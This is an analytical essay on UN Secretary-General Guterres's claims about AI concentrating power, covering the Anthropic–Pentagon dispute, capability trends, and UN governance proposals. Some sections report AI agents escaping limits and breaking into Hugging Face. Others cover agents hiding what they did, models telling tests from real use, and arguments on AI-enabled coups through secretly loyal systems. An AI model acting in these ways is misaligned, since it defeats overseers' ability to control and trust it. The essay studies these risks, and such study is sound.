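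VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Compared with that practice, Anthropic's draft would restrain the government, and its court requirement would force officials to give their reasons to a judge. This would suit the company, and it might also suit citizens who dislike secret decisions.

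Anthropic's critics disagree about what it wants. Safety advocates accused it of wanting too little law. But when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed tougher legislation in November, President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Both criticisms assume that Anthropic has a lot of influence, but influence over a draft falls short of control over what Congress passes.

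Elections are a better test of what the industry's money can buy. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. In the November 2026 midterms, the AI industry's groups did poorly and groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer. Transformer also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

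This is evidence against the idea that companies write their own rules, but it isn't decisive. AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the industry's candidates may have lost mainly because it was a very good year for Democrats. Some of the money on the winning side also came from an AI company, Anthropic, which had given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. And campaign money can influence legislation in ways that don't show up in election results. For example, a legislator who expects a lot of hostile advertisements may quietly drop a bill.

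Companies most clearly write their own rules where no law exists. VandeHei notes that the labs secure and police themselves. At least at first, the company that had trained a model that can find holes in the world's encryption decided how well to guard the model.

### Deciding how an army may use AI

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic came closer than any other company in 2026 to claiming a decision that had belonged to the state. Under a $200 million contract, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

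The Pentagon rejected any limits that a private contractor might impose, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. When its disagreement with Anthropic became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred it from government contracts. Within hours, OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

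Anthropic sued in March, calling the label unlawful retaliation. Later that month Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the label. According to the German broadcaster DW, she reasoned that the government was free not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it in public. In August she ruled for Anthropic again, this time permanently, and wrote that the law did not allow "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views".

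Her ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it had already completed about two thirds of its move to other systems by June, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Michael also insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" despite the ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

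The Pentagon had made a separate designation under a different law, which Anthropic challenged in Washington. On 25 September, three days after Guterres's speech, an appeals court upheld it two to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. The decision also supports restrictions on defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

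The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected officials and the law decide what an army may do, and that a supplier able to veto a lawful mission has a power nobody voted to give it. Anthropic can answer that any seller may set terms and any buyer may go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. That answer works as long as there are other good suppliers. If only one company had a model that an army couldn't do without, its terms of use would begin to restrict the army much as a law does.

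The attempt mostly failed. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. It had some leverage because the Pentagon took months to replace its model, but it didn't have a veto.

The case is also awkward for Guterres because the government refused a limit close to one of his absolute ones, that machines must never make life-and-death decisions, when a company defended it. Giving this company more power over this question would have served his aim. He would presumably reply that such a limit belongs in a treaty, where it wouldn't depend on an executive's conscience or the value of the next contract.

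### What states can still do

A sceptic would say that governments still have final authority over companies. They can refuse to buy, as the Pentagon did, or classify research, as the NSA reportedly may. They can also sue, as California did on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking skills in July. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot", which accepts that it was serious but not that it was unlawful, and the courts have not yet ruled.

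No company can do anything comparable to California. OpenAI has no police or prisons, and it needs the state to enforce its contracts, protect its trade secrets and let its suppliers build power lines. Even Anthropic's partial victory over the Pentagon came from another part of the American state, a federal judge. If the judges had all sided with the Pentagon, the company would have had no other recourse.

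This supports only a limited conclusion, though, because these powers are good for stopping and punishing but much less good for making anything. A lawsuit begins after the harm and can take years. A pause on research binds only the companies a government can reach, and Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted by Geo News, thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies will do the work instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. By some estimates, China's models are only 90 days behind.

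Very few states have the final say over AI companies. The US government can put pressure on OpenAI in a way that the Bahamas cannot. When a ministry in a small country comes to depend on an American model, some of its power passes to the company and some to the US government. Guterres's claim therefore fits most of the UN's 193 members much better than it fits the United States, though he spoke of "governments" as if they were all losing power together.

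### When companies and the state work together

Companies and governments don't have to be rivals. The NSA is reportedly considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and would limit what commercial users can do with AI models in cryptography. One of Geo News' sources said the US government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it. It is unclear whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If they took effect, they would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s.

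Under such an arrangement the state would gain the companies' discoveries in return for its powerful protection. The public would find it harder to learn what either was doing. Soghoian worries that the NSA both attacks and defends, so outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", as Wheatley quotes him. A flaw in encryption is useful to the agency only until someone fixes it.

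VandeHei takes a kinder view, calling the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". He has a point in this case, because publishing an attack before banks and hospitals had changed their systems would have been reckless, and somebody had to decide on the timing. But that reason for secrecy lasts only for the months it takes to repair the damage, so it doesn't justify permanently approving and rejecting models in private.

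A merger would also remove some of the checks that made the year's disputes public. People learned what the Pentagon wanted to do with AI because a company refused and went to court, and California can sue OpenAI because the state isn't its partner.

### Rule by a small group

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, take this worry to its extreme. They argue that AI could let a handful of people seize a country and hold it without much help from anyone else. The argument runs roughly as follows:

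1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power has so far needed many other people, such as soldiers, police and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, and their refusal is one of the main protections against tyranny.
3. Advanced AI could do much of their work.
4. A small group that controlled such AI would therefore need far fewer people to agree.

A hypothetical calculation shows why it matters how many people a coup needs. Suppose it needs 1,000 people, each of whom is 99 percent likely to go along with it, and a single refusal ruins it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Real conspirators can survive some refusals, and people watch one another before deciding, so the real difference would be smaller, but a coup that needs fewer people would still be more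 likely to succeed.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that stays hidden until the system is running something important, such as an army. Or a few people could have sole use of the strongest AI and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else. The culprit could be a head of state, a general or a company executive. The argument therefore depends on how few people control AI and how little they need everyone else, not on whether governments or companies hold it.

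Such a coup probably isn't close, because armies in 2026 still consist mostly of people, an AI system in a data centre can't arrest anybody, and its operators rely on workers who could cut off the electricity. These reasons get weaker as armies buy more autonomous weapons.

Competition is another obstacle. Several companies have models of similar quality, so the plotters' opponents would also have capable AI, which they could use to find hidden loyalties or defend their networks. But this balance might not last if AI speeds up AI research, and a developer that pulled far ahead might not release or even announce its best system.

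The plot also requires AI that reliably obeys the plotters. In July, OpenAI's agents did things their operators had not intended, which should discourage anyone from relying on such systems for a coup. Developers can also train models to refuse, but how much that helps depends largely on who sets the terms of use. Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are among the uses a would-be dictator would want most. The Pentagon's standard, "all lawful purposes", protects people only as long as the law does, and someone carrying out a coup may be able to change the law or ignore it.

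None of this shows that such a coup is likely. The argument depends on AI that can replace officials and soldiers in most of their work, and agents in 2026 still need human help with many research tasks that take a person a few hours. But the argument is a reason to care about concentration even in countries where the state firmly controls its companies.

### Whether "transfer" is the right word

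Power passes from governments to companies only if governments lose what companies gain. Governments did hold some of the power in these cases. State agencies largely did the highest-level code-breaking, and it is still up to the state which weapons its army uses. But the NSA still has its own tools, and the Pentagon got most of what it wanted.

The American government had already lost control over encryption in the 1990s, when it tried and failed to restrict the use and export of advanced encryption programs. If the NSA now gets its new rules, some of that power will move back from companies to the state.

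Much of the rest is new power that companies have built themselves. OpenAI did not take over its frontier models from a government, and no ministry used to answer a billion people's questions about their health, homework and marriages. Governments have mostly not kept up. A government can become weaker relative to these companies without losing any of the power it had.

Guterres could fairly answer that relative power is what matters, and that citizens who can't hold a company to account won't care where its power came from. But the word "transfer" affects what people ask for, because it suggests that governments should take back something that was theirs. With frontier AI, governments would be acquiring a power they have never had, and Davidson and his co-authors give reasons to fear a head of state who controls this power at least as much as a chief executive who does.

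## Whether AI is advancing faster than people can understand it

Even a government that could control every AI company would need to know what to require of them. Moyo quotes Guterres as telling the Assembly that AI was advancing "at extraordinary speed". Guterres also implied that people's understanding of it was falling further behind.

gap = what there is to understand − what people understand

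Suppose AI raises 100 important questions one year and researchers can answer 60 of them. A year later there are 200 questions and they can answer 130. The number of unanswered questions has grown from 40 to 70, but the share they can answer has risen from 60 to 65 percent. Whether understanding is falling behind or improving depends on which of these is measured.

Nobody can really count such questions, but people can compare how long research takes with how long a model stays in use. If researchers need eighteen months to find out what a model does to its users, and a much better model replaces it after six, their findings will describe something people have stopped using. Understanding would also be falling behind if tests stopped being useful faster than researchers could make new ones, or if AI kept surprising its own developers. It would be catching up if developers got better at predicting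 what their next model would do.

Slow lawmaking is a separate problem from poor understanding, because a parliament can be slow to regulate something that scientists understand well. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), an article for the UN's news service, reports experts' view that safety rules are struggling to keep pace with AI.

### How fast models are improving

A single test can't track progress for long, because it stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method, which estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test. In a standard form of such a model, with a for how sharply scores on the test rise:

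expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. If the leading model scored 50 percent today on a hypothetical test with a = 0.1, the faster rate would raise the leading score to 80 percent after one year, 94 percent after two and 98.5 percent after three, when the test would hardly distinguish between strong models.

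Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record score of 162 in June 2026. At the trend of 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 by November. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. This is well above the trend, but the scores have margins of error of several points, and one model is weak evidence of a lasting change.

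OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss look more dramatic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this measure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses that data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of 50 percent, a year at the old rate raises that to about 51 percent, and a year at the new rate to about 58 percent.

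Some of this has a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, which fits that account, but he adds that the sample of code is small.

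Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone tracking only loss would have missed this improvement, one of the biggest advances of those years.

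METR's best-known measure is the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length was doubling every four months in the original version, or growing eightfold in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The lengths were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a four-month doubling time, such an error would shift the date when models reach a given length by about five months. People therefore know how fast this measure is rising better than they know what a model can do today.

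Whether progress in the leading models has sped up a second time is disputed. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own version of the capability index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had the same one-off gain from reasoning models, since OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same about a year later.

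Guterres's claim doesn't depend on a second acceleration, however. Even if AI advances at a steady speed, the gap can widen if understanding grows more slowly. By Epoch AI's list, thirteen models in turn held the record between September 2024 and June 2026, with a new one arriving every seven or eight weeks on average.

### A billion users in two years

As evidence of AI's speed, Guterres said that the internet took fifteen years to reach a billion people and AI took two. The internet figure is about right counting from 1991, when the World Wide Web became public, since the world had roughly a billion internet users by 2005. Counting from 1983, when the internet adopted its present basic protocols, gives 22 years.

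Guterres's figure of two years for AI to reach a billion users looks too short. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and OpenAI reported 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. The two-year figure could be right if it counts everyone who saw an AI-written summary above their search results, but most of those people had not chosen to use AI. For chatbots, three years or a little more is a fairer estimate.

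That is still several times faster than the internet, but the comparison is uneven because the internet needed cables, computers and telephone lines, and AI companies could reach people who already had them. The number of users also doesn't show how much they rely on AI, since someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as a doctor who consults a model about every patient.

### What people know about the models

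Engineers can read every parameter in a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Pachocki calls the training that produces most of a model's intelligence "less interpretable" than conventional software design. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parameters do together. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team would shift from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that could produce useful results within eighteen months.

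The update also reported that Anthropic's researchers are making progress at translating a model's internal activity into text, and that the company already uses monitors based on such tools. Lindsey warned that they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Researchers are learning more about how models work inside, but a leading team no longer has a complete account as its main goal because it found this too difficult. A partial account may be enough to catch some dangerous behaviour.

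People know more about what models can do, but this knowledge goes out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest level of the FrontierMath test in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88 percent. Researchers had designed that level to be extremely hard, but it was useful for comparing leading models for only a few months.

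Tests of work that is hard to mark stay useful for longer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this work, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's summary of its November results, describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

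High scores can also mislead. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, AI agents' software repairs had all passed the automatic checks of a popular coding test, but the people who maintained the software would have rejected roughly half of them.

Some developers have had to release models without knowing how dangerous they were. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The company hadn't shown that the model would help, either. The safeguards were a sensible precaution, but the decision shows that a developer can finish building a model before it fully knows what the model can do.

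### How agents behave outside a test

People can't tell from a model's abilities how it will use them. During 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke out of the limits their developers had set, in ways the developers had not foreseen. The Scientific Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the breach of Hugging Face and released it on 21 September, the day before Guterres spoke.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release on the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it. An agent must have a goal its developers did not want, the ability to pursue it, and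 surroundings that let it do so. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

The Panel concludes that people neglected basic cybersecurity, which they know how to improve. It considers a second lesson more serious: current training can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better cybersecurity would help less with this problem, since an agent that understands a safeguard might plan around it. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

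The brief supports Guterres only in part. If researchers had long warned of the three conditions, they understood the general danger before the incident, and part of the failure was not acting on that knowledge, which more research would not fix. Developers still didn't foresee what these particular agents would do.

Research on AI behaviour is also difficult because a model may recognise that it is being tested. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment covering 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test of its behaviour may not behave well elsewhere. This is probably the best evidence for Guterres's claim, because an existing method of understanding models becomes less reliable as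 they become more capable.

### What AI does to jobs

Guterres warned about labour markets in 2017, and economists still disagree about how AI is affecting them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

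These results don't necessarily conflict. An employer can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone, so hiring falls first and headcount follows later, if at all. The countries also differ, and young people's hiring depends on interest rates and the wider economy as well as on AI. Researchers need several years of data to separate these causes, but the models change every few months, so a study of employment since 2022 mostly describes the effects of chatbots that today's agents have replaced.

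Measured in time, understanding lags furthest behind on AI's effects on people. It took about four years of widespread use to produce mixed evidence about one group of workers. Effects on children's learning or on what voters believe will probably be harder to establish, because nobody records them as regularly as governments record jobs.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that affects every new technology. While it is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many firms, habits and laws depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

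Guterres made a similar point in Geneva in July. He said that people alive today may be the last who can decide how humans and machines will live together, and that the door "will not stay open long", according to *Setting the Scene*, a United Nations transcript of the session. At the same meeting, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, compared AI with earlier inventions. She said that the steam engine disrupted factory work over years, and that governments deliberately slowed the spread of nuclear technology because of its dangers.

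AI fits the dilemma imperfectly. A company can retrain or withdraw a model in days, so the model itself stays easy to change, unlike a country's roads. But people's dependence on AI becomes harder to reverse. A hospital that has stopped training staff to read scans can switch AI suppliers quite easily, but it may need ten years to return to working without AI. Models that anyone can download are also harder to change, since their developers can't recall them.

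Collingridge thought people should keep decisions easy to reverse, so that they could correct mistakes once they noticed them, rather than try to predict everything. For the hospital this might mean keeping some staff in practice and signing short contracts. That would cost money, and a rival that did neither would look more efficient until something went wrong. Slowing AI's development would also gain time, but it would do little to keep the hospital's decisions reversible if the hospital went on dismissing its staff.

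### Slow economies and fast researchers

An optimist could argue that even if AI's capabilities advance quickly, their effects may arrive slowly enough to study. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If AI were already transforming most work, that rate should have been rising.

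The economist Robert Solow made a similar observation in 1987, when he said computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity picked up in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around computers. If AI follows that course, governments have some years to learn about its effects on jobs and wages.

This reply works well for the economy as a whole but less well for sudden harms, because a break-in by AI agents takes hours and doesn't show up in productivity figures. Slow effects also make the Collingridge dilemma worse in one respect, since firms can come to depend on AI years before anybody can measure what it has done. The average may also hide a large change for a small group, such as young programmers.

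Optimists also argue that AI speeds up research on AI itself. Agents already do much of the work inside the leading companies, and they can run safety experiments as well as capability ones. The experiment on whether models recognise tests, for instance, used AI agents as investigators. If agents help people understand AI as much as they help advance it, the gap between progress and understanding need not widen.

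But AI may help more with improving models than with understanding them and their effects. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures it examined, mostly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Research on improving a model can also be checked, since a developer can run the new version and see whether it scores higher. An explanation of why a model behaved badly, or a forecast of how it will affect schools, is much harder to check. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though the newer models' improvement suggests that this weakness may not last. While it does, AI probably widens the gap between AI progress and people's understanding of it.

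Guterres's claim mostly holds for how models behave and for what AI does to society. It is weaker for how models work internally, where researchers started from very little and have made real progress.

### From people to machines

The third shift in power Guterres described, from people to machines, follows partly from this lack of understanding. People who can't check a machine's work either refuse to use it or take its results on trust. In Geneva he proposed that machines can inform high-stakes decisions in justice, health care and policing, but humans must make those decisions and answer for them.

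A rule that a person must make the decision is easier to follow on paper than in practice. Suppose an official has to approve or reject 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, and must write a report explaining why whenever he disagrees with one. He will probably approve nearly all of them. Legally, he would still be the person who decides, but the system and whoever designed it would have most of the influence over the outcome.

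Guterres put several situations under this heading. An AI agent that goes rogue takes control that nobody gave it. A general who deploys an autonomous weapon gives control away on purpose, and can in principle take it back. The official still has his authority but can no longer use it properly. Preventing the first situation requires better engineering, while the other two depend on what people choose to delegate and how much time they have to check it.

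*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that humanity could lose control without any machine going rogue. It says that economies and states have mostly served people's interests, partly because they needed people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps humans in charge of every decision will lose business to a faster rival, and a government that insists on human officials may fall behind its neighbours. As people lose economic influence, they also have less say over the law, which makes further losses harder to resist.

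Taxes show how this might work. Suppose a government collects 85 percent of its revenue from people's wages and spending. A strike that stops half of those tax payments costs it 42.5 percent of its revenue, so it has to listen. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and people only 15 percent, the same strike costs it 7.5 percent, and the government can ignore it even though striking is still legal.

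In Kulveit's argument, possibly no group ends up in control, whereas Davidson and his co-authors fear a coup in which a small group uses AI to seize power.

A critic can reply that people's influence doesn't come only from being useful. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway draws a large income from oil and still treats its citizens well, because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. People would also own the AI companies, directly or through their pension funds, and could have their own AI advisers to warn them when a law or a contract worked against them. If AI does what its users ask, people who can see that they are losing influence should be able to use AI to defend it.

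The reply shows that disempowerment isn't inevitable and that countries with strong institutions have a better chance of avoiding it, but not that those institutions would survive if people lost their economic importance. Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, so neither Norway nor any other country is a test of a state that could manage without its people. The reply also relies on AI advisers that faithfully serve their users, which developers in 2026 cannot yet guarantee.

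## Whether his proposals would spread or restrain this power

A government worried about concentrated power can try to spread it to more holders, make its current holders accountable, or slow its growth. Guterres proposed some of each, but most of his proposals concern accountability. The table sorts the requests Moyo reports from the September speech, along with a fund and a network Guterres had promoted earlier in the year.

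| Proposal | Main effect on power |
|---|---|
| Sharing information about new safety risks | Makes holders answerable |
| Joint testing and common safeguards | Makes holders answerable |
| AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight | Makes holders answerable |
| Protecting children from unregulated systems | Makes holders answerable |
| Human control over life-and-death decisions | Makes holders answerable |
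| Responsible pacing of AI development | Slows its growth |
| Including developing countries in AI's benefits | Spreads it |
| Global Fund for AI | Spreads it |
| Network for capacity-building | Spreads it |

The proposals for spreading power would all give something to countries that have little AI, but none would take anything from those who hold the most power, for example by limiting how much compute one company may own. This approach fits Guterres's conclusion that the danger is "technology without accountability", but it does little to remedy the concentration he complains about.

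In July Guterres called for a pledge under which companies would test any system a child can reach, stop their models from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human. The pledge would restrict what companies do with their systems, but it would not require them to give up any chips.

Accountability can still shift some power to buyers. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a lab should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this "kill switch" to be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But using the switch would also leave the country's own hospitals and ministries without the model, so it would work best for a country with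 a second supplier.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the same summit that companies should have to accept security principles before entering a market. The European Union, with about 450 million people, could probably get companies to comply by threatening to exclude them, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000, probably could not.

### Three billion dollars

The Global Fund for AI grew out of the Global Digital Compact, in which member states asked Guterres only for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes his report the next year, which set out how every country might reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". In New Delhi in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion for the fund, to pay for skills, data and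 affordable computing power. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was less than 1 percent of a single tech company's annual revenue, which is true of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year, such as Amazon.

The $3 billion fund would equal about 0.6 percent of the nearly $500 billion that, by Guterres's figure, private investors put into AI infrastructure in 2025. He did not say how many years the money should last. The fund would hardly reduce concentration. If many small newcomers invested $3 billion alongside $500 billion from existing companies, a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000 would fall to about 1,976.

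The money would matter much more to the countries that received it. Suppose the fund spent a third of its $3 billion renting chips at $2 an hour each. It could rent about 57,000 chips for a year, or 380 for each of 150 countries with virtually no AI compute. Under the earlier example's assumptions, 380 chips would run about 760 AI agents around the clock. A health ministry could put those to good use, but they would be no help in building a frontier model.

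If pooled, all 57,000 chips could complete the earlier example's $33 million training run in about twelve days. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Barbados summit proposed similar shared regional pools, which would guarantee countries a basic level of computing power. Countries sharing a pool would have to agree on whose model to train first.

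In July Guterres said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. In late November, the UN's news service still described the fund as a proposal and reported no pledges. The summit's final statement urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries but did not commit them to any amount.

The capacity-building network is cheaper and further along. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it, according to Global Issues. It can spread knowledge of how to use and test AI, but its members will still need a source of chips.

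### What the UN can compel

None of the UN's three main AI initiatives can compel a company or a government to do anything. The Global Digital Compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution and has no penalties. The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion. The Scientific Panel can publish its assessments, but it has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results.

The first Dialogue ended with a co-chairs' summary of the discussions and of where views seemed to converge. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The Dialogue has therefore given more countries a voice in the discussion, but they cannot outvote anyone there because the Dialogue does not pass laws.

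Before either body had met, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called them a "symbolic triumph" that looked "mostly powerless" in practice. That still seems right about their formal powers, but it may underrate the Panel's influence, because governments can't write a common safety test until they agree on what to test for. Scientific assessments of the ozone layer had no legal force either, but they gave governments grounds for the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals.

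The AI Risk Management Framework is meant to go further. The UN says it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that couldn't otherwise apply it. Some of this already exists in law. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California, New York and China all require companies to report serious AI incidents, in New York's case within about 72 hours. A framework could start by having governments share those reports with one another.

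At the Barbados summit Guterres asked member states to develop the framework "within the next year", but they had not begun to negotiate it. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead, and President Trump has rejected global control of AI outright. The UN had not yet chosen the next Secretary-General, who will inherit the proposal in January. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested six results for the Dialogue that would need several years, including a common way of evaluating frontier models.

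The ban on autonomous weapons has been under discussion the longest. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that government experts are still discussing a binding treaty under an existing convention on conventional weapons. That convention works by consensus, so one state can hold up the rest. In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. On 24 November 2026 he was still asking the Security Council for negotiations to start, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

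### The Cold War comparison

Guterres used a version of his Cold War comparison a year earlier, when he cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as proof that countries can control dangerous technologies, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*.

The Cold War produced two different kinds of agreement. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline so that their leaders could communicate quickly in an emergency, but it did not limit either side's weapons. In 1972 they signed the first agreement to cap their missile launchers, which each side checked by photographing the other's launch sites from satellites.

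A cap on weapons requires much more than a hotline, which needs only two governments that want to avoid fighting by accident. A cap was possible because there were few parties, the weapons could be counted, and the states that signed also owned them.

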